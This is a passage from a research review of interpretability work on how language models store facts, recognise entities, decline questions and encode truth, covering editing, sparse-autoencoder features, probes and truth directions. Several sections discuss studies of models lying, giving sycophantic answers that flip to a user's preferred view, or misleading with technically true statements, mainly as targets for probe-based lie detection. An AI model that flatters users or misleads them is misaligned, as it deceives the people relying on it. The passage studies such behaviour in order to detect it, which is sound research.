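A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but the model may have originally stored it elsewhere. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and found many of them outside the layers that editing methods usually change. They then edited each fact at several layers. If tracing located the stored fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default in this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

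Part of the reason may be that ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods and other measures of success. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have accumulated, so many layers could store a fact, and some happen to.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example in *KnowledgeDebugger* that supports the idea of overriding. They converted GPT-2 XL's activations after each layer into token scores, as the model does after the last layer. For Elon Musk's birthplace, a token related to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. The edited model therefore seems to produce its answer by a different process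 from the original model.

The traced location also depends on wording. Benz and colleagues traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20 of GPT-2 XL with three phrasings of the same fact. They tried only a handful of examples, and the results did tend to fall in the same region of the model. Tracing therefore seems more trustworthy about a broad band of layers than about a single one. (*Moir*, a 2026 paper on editing, reports similar peaks in base and post-trained versions of the same model.)

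*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separates the two questions more clearly, in models that fill in masked tokens. Tracing agreed closely with two other ways of locating a fact, one based on gradients and one on switching off MLPs. But across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, and only 0.33 in another, Dream. Tracing can thus correctly locate a fact in the activations without identifying which weights to change.

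The noise also makes it hard to separate knowledge from other features, because it removes the subject's identity, and with it both the facts about the subject and any signal that the name is familiar. Restoring an activation may bring back all of these at once. To study recognition on its own, researchers need to compare names that are familiar to the model with names that are not.

### Features for known and unknown names

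In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) compared known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

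They then applied ready-made sparse autoencoders to the activation at the last token of each name. For every feature *j* they computed a separation score,

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where *f* is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Since a feature might work only for films, they took each feature's lowest score over the four types of name and picked the feature for which this was highest. Reversing the subtraction gave the best feature for unknown names. They excluded features that were often active on random text.

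In Gemma 2 2B the scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9. The chosen known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The names a model knows are usually also more famous, so the features could track fame instead of knowledge. The unknown-entity features were active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the known-entity features less often. One would expect this if the features track what the model has learned, but a new song can also be obscure, so the result does not rule out that the features track fame.

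Ferrando and colleagues next asked the post-trained version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names of each type while steering it. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline almost all of them. When they changed the weights so that no component could write along that direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

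For example, without steering, the model said that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, and declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player. With the unknown-entity direction added, it said it could not provide personal details such as James's birthplace. With the known-entity direction added, it described Brown as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activation they changed, so these answers are better evidence of what the directions can do than of how strongly they act on ordinary questions.

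Recognition also affects how the model recalls facts. Ferrando and colleagues patched activations from prompts with known names into prompts with unknown ones. They found that early attention steps gather a name into its last token, and that later attention heads, the separate units within an attention step, fetch facts from there. These later heads attend more to known names, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to names the model knew. When the steered model declined the question about LeBron James, it may therefore have had trouble retrieving "Akron", which was still in its weights, as well as a stronger tendency to decline.

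The same directions had less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma 2 2B favoured "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the known-entity direction strengthened this tendency only slightly.

### Declining as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe how such a signal might control refusal in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a 30-million-feature substitute for the model's MLPs and traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. They then checked the resulting diagrams by changing features in the original model.

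One test used the name Michael Batkin, which is unfamiliar to the model. The model completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked in a conversation which sport he plays, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it had no record of such a person. The apology depended on a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group directly, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate the group, and these too seem to become active by default whenever a name appears.

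The model answers when something suppresses the "can't answer" features that are active by default. When the same question was asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" group. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they inhibited those features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

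Models can make up an answer when they recognise a name but lack the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the question about Jordan were weakly active. Inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less familiar researcher, none of the known-answer features was active, and the model declined without intervention. The features apparently responded to Karpathy's name, even though the question required knowledge of his papers. Similarly, a model asked who taught George Eliot the piano might invent a teacher because it recognises Eliot's name.

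The evidence for this circuit has gaps. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, whereas activating the corresponding feature in Gemma 2 2B stopped that model from giving LeBron James's birthplace. The interventions in Haiku also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from that quarter.

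Even so, both studies support the view that knowledge and refusal can be distinct features, each with its own direction and its own probe, and still fail the test of independent control. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature is active on the statement "I just watched the movie 20 Angry Men", which gives the model nothing to decline. Ferrando and colleagues also found the feature with autoencoders trained on the base model, before post-training had taught the model to decline questions about unknown entities. The feature is therefore not simply a refusal signal, although changing it changes refusals. Lindsey and colleagues found a structure in Haiku roughly like that of the toy model $R = R_0 - K$, in which refusal equals a default minus a knowledge signal.

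This link also makes knowledge harder to measure. If a model answers fewer questions correctly after an intervention, the intervention may have removed facts, or it may have weakened the recognition that normally suppresses the default refusal. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers helps, but a model may refuse whether or not it still stores the fact.

### Answers the model ranks first but does not give

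A model that attempts an answer can also fail to give one that it has the information to identify. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure this with a definition of knowledge that covers many candidate answers instead of a single reply. For a question *q*, take every pair of a correct answer *a* and a plausible incorrect answer *ã*. Given a method *S* of scoring answers, knowledge is the fraction of these pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

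$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

Here Ω is the set of pairs, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the ranking is right and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the scoring method. An external method may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one may also use its activations. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

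One of their questions asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two of the candidate answers were correct and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Internal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
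| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked rightly** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K_q$ is 3/8. Adjusting that probability for answer length lowers $K_q$ to 2/8. The model does better when asked whether a given answer is correct, although "Volvo Buses" then ties with "BMW Group". The probe ranks all the pairs correctly.

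Although the probe ranked the candidates perfectly, it would have rejected all six in a yes-or-no test with a threshold of 0.5. It gave "Volvo Buses" a less than 50% chance of being correct, and "Volvo" only 8%. The definition requires only that correct answers score higher than wrong ones for the same question, which is easier than separating true statements from false ones on every subject.

The main experiment covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each from post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model graded the answers. The probe ranked pairs better than all three external methods for every model and every type of question, by an average of 40% in relative terms. (If the best external method ranked 50% of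 pairs correctly, a 40% relative gain would put the probe at 70%.) The gap varied widely between models, at 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the correct answer never appeared in the samples, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it. An answer with a probability of *p* on each attempt is absent from 1,000 samples with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is about 5% for *p* = 0.003. Most of the missing answers must therefore have been very improbable, and a few hundred more samples would rarely have produced them.

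Better selection can help only when the samples include a correct answer. Across the three models, the ordinary method of taking the most probable token at each step answered 21.2% of questions correctly. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the missing correct answers were added to the candidates, the same probe reached 32.0%.

### Does the probe supply the knowledge?

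The probe is a trained classifier, so some of the knowledge it appears to find in the model might come from the probe's own training. It could have learned facts from its 2,000 training questions, or differences in wording between right and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the people and things in the training and test questions. They also trained classifiers on only the text of the same questions and answers, using either word counts or averaged token embeddings from Qwen3-32B. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these classifiers scored between 49% and 51%, no better than guessing, while the probe scored 64%.

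The check makes it unlikely that the probe memorised useful facts or relied on simple features of the wording. A preference for probable answers would not explain the result either, because the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples would then rank near the bottom.

The comparison between internal and external knowledge is less secure. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the external scores had no such training, so part of the 40% gap may come from the training itself. The definition requires the internal method to beat every possible external one, but the experiment tried only three. A classifier trained on the same questions to combine the model's output probabilities might narrow the gap. But a better internal method than a linear probe might widen it, which is why Gekhman and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound.

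The gap also depends on how well a model responds to the prompt used. Asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct was the best external method in every case, and it worked especially well in Llama, which is why Llama's gap is so small. Gemma's gap might be larger partly because Gemma responds poorly to that question. If a better prompt closed the gap, the knowledge would no longer count as hidden under this definition, even though the model's weights would be the same.

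Finally, the probe can only score an answer that is supplied to it. Its success on answers the model does not give shows that the activations help distinguish the right answer from wrong ones when both are supplied, as in a multiple-choice exam. The model may still have no way to get from the question to the right answer. To show that it does, researchers would have to supply only the question, change the model's activations on it, and get the model to write the answer.

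## Truthfulness: the direction that separates true statements from false ones

Gekhman and colleagues' probe scores proposed answers to a question. Researchers often say such a probe detects truthfulness, and they use the same word for probes that detect false statements and probes that detect lying. The word therefore covers three different properties. Truth belongs to a statement, whoever wrote it, and correctness belongs to the model's own answer. Honesty depends on whether speakers say what they believe and don't try to mislead.

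Suppose a user asks whether the statement "Charles Dickens wrote *Middlemarch*" is true, and the model replies "No". The statement is false and the answer is correct, so a truth probe should give a low score and a correctness probe a high one. If a model's weights wrongly link the novel to Dickens, the model is honest but incorrect when it names him as the author, and dishonest but correct if it follows an instruction to lie and happens to name George Eliot.

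A true statement can also be dishonest. An estate agent who knows a house has termites might tell a buyer that the last inspection found none, without adding that the inspector looked only at the roof. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines lying as outputting a false statement, when there is an incentive to, despite "knowing" the truth. The agent's reply is not a lie by this definition, and even a perfect truth probe would classify it as true. Berger (2026) tested three open models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false.

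### Learning truth from labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made an early and influential attempt to detect truth in activations, reported in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They built most of their 6,084 statements from tables of facts about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. True statements used an item's own entry ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and false ones used an entry from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They used ChatGPT to generate a sixth set of statements, made up of scientific facts and their opposites.

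A small neural network learned to predict whether a statement was true from the language model's activations at one layer. It was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning which cities go with which countries. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy with activations from OPT-6.7b and 83% with LLaMA2-7b. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave 54%, barely better than guessing.

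Azaria and Mitchell also compared their classifier with the probability that OPT assigns to a sentence. That probability is lower for longer sentences and for sentences with rare words. OPT assigned a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to "The Earth is flat" and about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to "The world is round and rotates", so the false sentence was more than ten thousand times as probable. The classifier scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.62.

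The classifier did less well on 245 sentences that OPT had written. About half were true, but it labelled roughly 70% as true, and its accuracy was at most 64%. When the researchers used some of these sentences to choose a stricter cut-off, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The activations therefore still helped to separate true sentences from false ones, but the best cut-off had shifted.

The method is still in use, though not always to separate true statements from false ones. *LUMOS* (2026) uses it to measure whether an option correctly answers a multiple-choice question. It joins the question to each of its four options, scores the activation at the final token and picks the option with the highest score.

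### Finding a direction without labels

Labels are available only where people already know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed using logic instead, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe cannot simply detect the final word. A linear probe then assigns the two texts probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

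$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

averaged over all questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second, a probe that always gave 0.5 would be a perfect solution. With both terms, that probe has a loss of 0.25, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Burns and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-J and T5, on ten datasets that ranged from film reviews to common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the data. For the other five, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from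 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model's activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones even though its output had become less accurate.

Properties other than truth can also satisfy the loss. If every question came with a user's opinion, "this answer agrees with the user" would be true of exactly one text in each pair, so a probe for agreement could reach zero loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out more generally that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent feature left may not be knowledge. The loss also does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

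### Marks and Tegmark's experiments

Marks and Tegmark returned to training probes on labeled statements, but used simpler ones so that if a probe failed, the model's ignorance was unlikely to be the reason. They used templates to write statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and how two numbers compare ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). They also added versions with "not" and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and tested the probes on three messier datasets from earlier work. They used the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

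They used patching to decide where to look. They gave the model a prompt ending with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and copied in activations from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the answer TRUE became more likely when they copied activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or at the final position, where the model forms its answer. They took their directions from the end of the statement, before the model begins to answer.

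Probes transferred between topics better in larger models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. In the smallest model, activations on number comparisons instead clustered by surface details, such as whether the sentence contained the word "eighty".

To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark steered along them while a model labelled Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE. They scaled each direction so that adding it once would shift the probe's output from its average for false statements to its average for true ones. The table uses the measure of effect defined earlier, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch.

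| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Number comparisons, difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

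A direction learned from statements about cities made the models treat false claims about Spanish words largely as true. Directions found by difference of means usually had a larger effect than those found by logistic regression, though the two methods classified the translations about equally well. A probe trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified translations better than one trained on "larger than" alone, but in the 13-billion-parameter model its direction had a much smaller effect in making false statements be treated as true (0.26 against 0.71).

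### Statements with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on statements that contained few negations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier for a version of LLaMA with 33 billion parameters. It classified scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer, but negated versions of such facts with only 37% to 41%, which is worse than random guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in ordinary statements.

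Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation on a statement about topic *i* as

$$a \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so only for affirmative statements, and its sense is reversed when the statement contains "not".

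A researcher who uses only affirmative statements finds the sum $t_G + t_P$, because *p* never changes. On a true negated statement, truth contributes $t_G - t_P$ to the activation, and the probe's reading of it is

$$(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the reading is negative and the probe classifies true negations as false. If the lengths are equal, the reading is zero and the probe does no better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann's classifier was not linear, but the first case would explain how it could do worse than chance.

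The formula also fits a result Marks and Tegmark found in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. In early layers, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite. In later layers they became perpendicular, then aligned. In Bürger and colleagues' terms, $t_P$ would be longer than $t_G$ at first, then the same length, then shorter. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like close association, and then truth. Association would link Paris with France whether or not the sentence contains "not".

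Bürger and colleagues tested their account mainly on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. After training on five topics, $t_G$ classified both affirmative and negated statements on the sixth with high accuracy. $t_P$ classified the affirmative statements well but got nearly all the negated ones wrong, as the formula implies. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

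The researchers found no other important direction in statements containing "and" or "or", but a classifier built on $t_G$ was only 75% accurate on these statements, compared with 94% on unseen topics. True and false statements about cities also remained separable after the researchers removed both directions from the activations, so some of what distinguishes them is specific to that topic.

Bürger and colleagues also had LLaMA3-8B-Instruct play roles such as an estate agent, with and without a reason to lie. In the revised version of their paper, they report 94% accuracy in detecting the lies. This is a much harder case than templated statements about cities, but the lies were false as well as dishonest, so the test cannot show which property the classifier detects. The classifier might miss an agent who misled the buyer with true statements.

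### Cones of several directions

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked how many perpendicular directions can change a model's truth judgements. They borrowed the idea of a cone from Wollschläger and colleagues' work on refusal. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular vectors in which no vector has a negative weight:

$$v = \lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

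If the model uses all of these vectors in the same way, any direction inside the cone should have a similar effect.

The models were post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion), and they had to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, elements and animals. An optimisation procedure searched for vectors that would make the model say "Yes" to false statements when added, and "No" to true ones when ablated, while ablation barely changed its replies to unrelated instructions. Yu and colleagues then drew 64 random directions from each cone and measured how often ablating them turned a truthful answer into an untruthful one.

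With one direction, the rate was at least 98.6% in every model. With five, it was still 100% in Qwen2.5-7B and 14B and 97.3% in Gemma 2 9B, but it fell to 65.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and 27.1% in Gemma 2 2B. Replies to the unrelated instructions changed little.

These results leave some doubt about whether the cones represent truth. A direction that only made the model more likely to say "Yes" would also meet the conditions for true and false statements. The unrelated instructions would rarely reveal this, because few of them call for a yes or a no. Asking whether each statement is false would help distinguish a truth direction from a "Yes" direction, because the two should then have opposite effects. This objection applies less to Marks and Tegmark's directions, because they come from statements the model read without being asked to judge them.

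Yu and colleagues also present the cones as evidence that the difference of means captures only part of truth. In Gemma 2 9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, and the others had cosines of around 10⁻⁹. Random directions in a model of this size would typically have cosines of around 0.02. The much smaller values suggest that the procedure itself made the other vectors perpendicular to the difference of means. If so, their near-zero cosines are not evidence about how the model arranges truth.

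The number of directions needed to separate true statements from false ones may also depend on what the model knows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in small models, the larger the share of facts the model cannot produce, the worse a single axis performs relative to a full linear probe.

### From reading truth to representing it

The argument that a model represents truth, and does not merely have activations from which a probe can predict it, needs four premises:

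1. A probe separates true statements from false ones on topics outside its training data.
2. Truth explains this success better than any other property of the statements does.
3. Changing the activations along the probe's direction changes what the model does with a statement.
4. The change is the one to expect if the direction stands for truth, and it extends beyond a single kind of output.

There is good evidence that the truth direction transfers between topics for short, uncontroversial statements in models with at least seven billion parameters, as long as the training data include negations. Transfer to other kinds of task is less reliable. Researchers mainly disagree about whether truth is the best explanation for the transfer between topics. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on transformed versions of the original statements and concludes that representations of truthfulness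 rely on superficial resemblance.

#### Likely text

A probe that separates true statements from false ones could be detecting how probable the text is, since models are trained to predict text and true sentences are often more probable than false ones. Negation reverses this relation. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. A probe that detects probable text should therefore fail on the negated statements, but the better truth probes succeed on them.

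Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes only detect how probable a text is. They trained other probes on non-factual passages that ended in either the most probable token or the hundredth most probable. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, so likelihood does not explain the truth probes' accuracy.

The steering results are less clear. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for likely text had an effect of 0.70 on false translations, not far below the 0.85 of the best truth direction. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why it worked so well. Part of the reason may be that truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish translations, so making a statement seem likelier has much the same result as making it seem truer. Steering on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would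 be a better test.

#### What people commonly say

A probe might instead detect whether a statement agrees with what most texts say. The model could not work this out from how often the sentence itself appears, because hardly anyone writes that Paris is not in Egypt. It would have to recall what texts usually say about Paris and then apply the "not", which is already close to representing truth. In these experiments, the true statements are also the ones that agree with most texts, and Marks and Tegmark accept that their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

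Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how training on text could produce such a feature. They suppose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one false statement can then better predict the next statement.

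They trained a one-layer transformer on pairs of simple facts, in which either both facts were correct or both had random answers. In a simplified version of the mechanism, the model's attention step adds

$$-s + s' + a - a'$$

to the residual stream. Here *s* stands for the subject in the text, *a* for the answer the model has memorised for it, *a*′ for the answer in the text, and *s*′ for the subject to which that answer belongs. If the statement is true, *a*′ equals *a* and *s*′ equals *s*, so everything cancels. If it is false, four perpendicular vectors remain, with a combined length of 2. The model then rescales the whole activation to a fixed length, so the extra material leaves less room for the prediction of the next answer. The model is therefore less confident after a false statement, and a linear probe can tell the two cases apart.

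A version of the model that learned all its weights memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. The mechanism depends on stored knowledge and affects output confidence, so knowledge, truthfulness and confidence are parts of one computation in this small model.

Ravfogel and colleagues do not expect large models to work exactly this way, but they found related behaviour in LLaMA3-8B. When a question about which language someone speaks followed two false sentences, the right answer was about 4.5 times less probable than when it followed two true ones. Adding a difference-of-means truth direction tended to make the right answer more probable, even after false sentences. This supports the claim that the direction affects more than the labels TRUE and FALSE, although the test covered only one model and one kind of fact.

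However, "true" in the toy model means only that an answer is the usual one for its subject in the training data. If most of the training text had named Dickens as the author of *Middlemarch*, the same mechanism would have marked that false claim as true. For good evidence that a model represents truth and not just common opinion, researchers would therefore need to test it on popular misconceptions that it can correct from other things it has learned.

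Some philosophers reject the whole argument because they think a system trained only to predict the next word cannot represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this objection fails. Levinstein and Herrmann, despite their doubts about the probes, likewise argue that a system may need to track truth in order to do something else well. They consider it largely an empirical question whether a language model does so.

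## One truth direction or several, and whether it tracks truth or recall

Most of the evidence for a truth direction comes from short statements written by researchers. Servedio (2025) argues that using such artificial statements limits how well probes carry over to text that a model writes itself. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let the base and post-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B answer questions freely, then trained probes to detect which answers were wrong. Their ten datasets included trivia, mathematics, labelling film reviews as positive or negative, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. They left out questions that a model declined to answer.

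The correctness signal was strongest at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions in post-trained Mistral-7B, a probe had an AUROC of 0.85 at the last token of the answer, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the whole reply. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, the AUROC was 0.76.

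A probe trained on one dataset worked on another only when both required a similar skill, such as recalling facts. Across different skills, it did no better than scores calculated from the model's output probabilities. *No Answer Needed* reports a similar limit for probes that predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. These probes generalised less well to mathematical reasoning.

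Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth, and they present this as a challenge to Marks and Tegmark. But Orgad's probes predict whether the model's own answers are wrong, while Marks and Tegmark's predict whether a given statement is true. A probe for errors may detect signs that a question is difficult, and those signs could differ between arithmetic and trivia even if the model represents true statements the same way in both. A fairer test of one truth direction would keep the task fixed and vary only the kind of truth.

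### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues ran such a test on Llama-3.3-70B. They collected statements that are true or false by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), as a matter of fact ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), by logic, or within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). A fifth set described ethical and unethical acts. Probes trained on any one of the five sets also worked well on the other four.

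The same probes failed on two sets of lies. To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions with no context. They then repeated each question with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. If it kept its original answer with the same biography and question, they counted the reply as honest. The label depends on whether the model changed its earlier answer, so it tracks honesty more closely than truth.

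For the other set, they placed true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They labeled the true statements as lies because those went against what the user asked for. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on the ordinary statements. A probe that detected only literal truth would have learned to classify true statements as lies and scored near 0, while one that detected whether a statement fits the user's expectations should have scored near 1. The actual score was between the two but closer to the one expected for literal truth.

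The label's meaning thus changes in both failures. This makes them better evidence that factual truth and honesty have different directions than that factual truth has several directions.

### Layer, instructions and difficulty

Probes can also fail to transfer when every label refers to plain factual truth. For *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four post-trained Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

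A probe trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new examples from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 it classified almost every negated statement wrongly. It began to classify both kinds correctly only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues attribute this to the two directions that Bürger and colleagues had found, a general one and one that reverses when a statement is negated. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. The two-direction structure therefore seems to be a stage in the computation rather than a fixed property of the model.

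Instructions also changed the direction. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Other ways of asking the model to judge the statement gave nearly the same direction. Instructions also helped some probes work on other kinds of statements. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly to factual statements without an instruction, but its average AUROC on them was 0.96 with one. Perhaps the model does less to work out whether a statement is true when it isn't asked to judge it.

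The researchers varied difficulty using statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country, for example that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. To judge that statement, the model has to locate five cities and count the German ones. A probe trained on a two-city version scored 0.57 on the five-city statements, barely better than guessing, but one trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained some information about truth that the two-city probe missed.

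Other failures are harder to interpret. Even a probe trained on equations with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, scored only 0.59 on equations of that kind when the prompt asked whether they were correct. The model may not have worked out the result by the time the probe reads its activations, in which case there is no judgement to detect. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could solve these problems, and they acknowledge that the harder statements are also longer.

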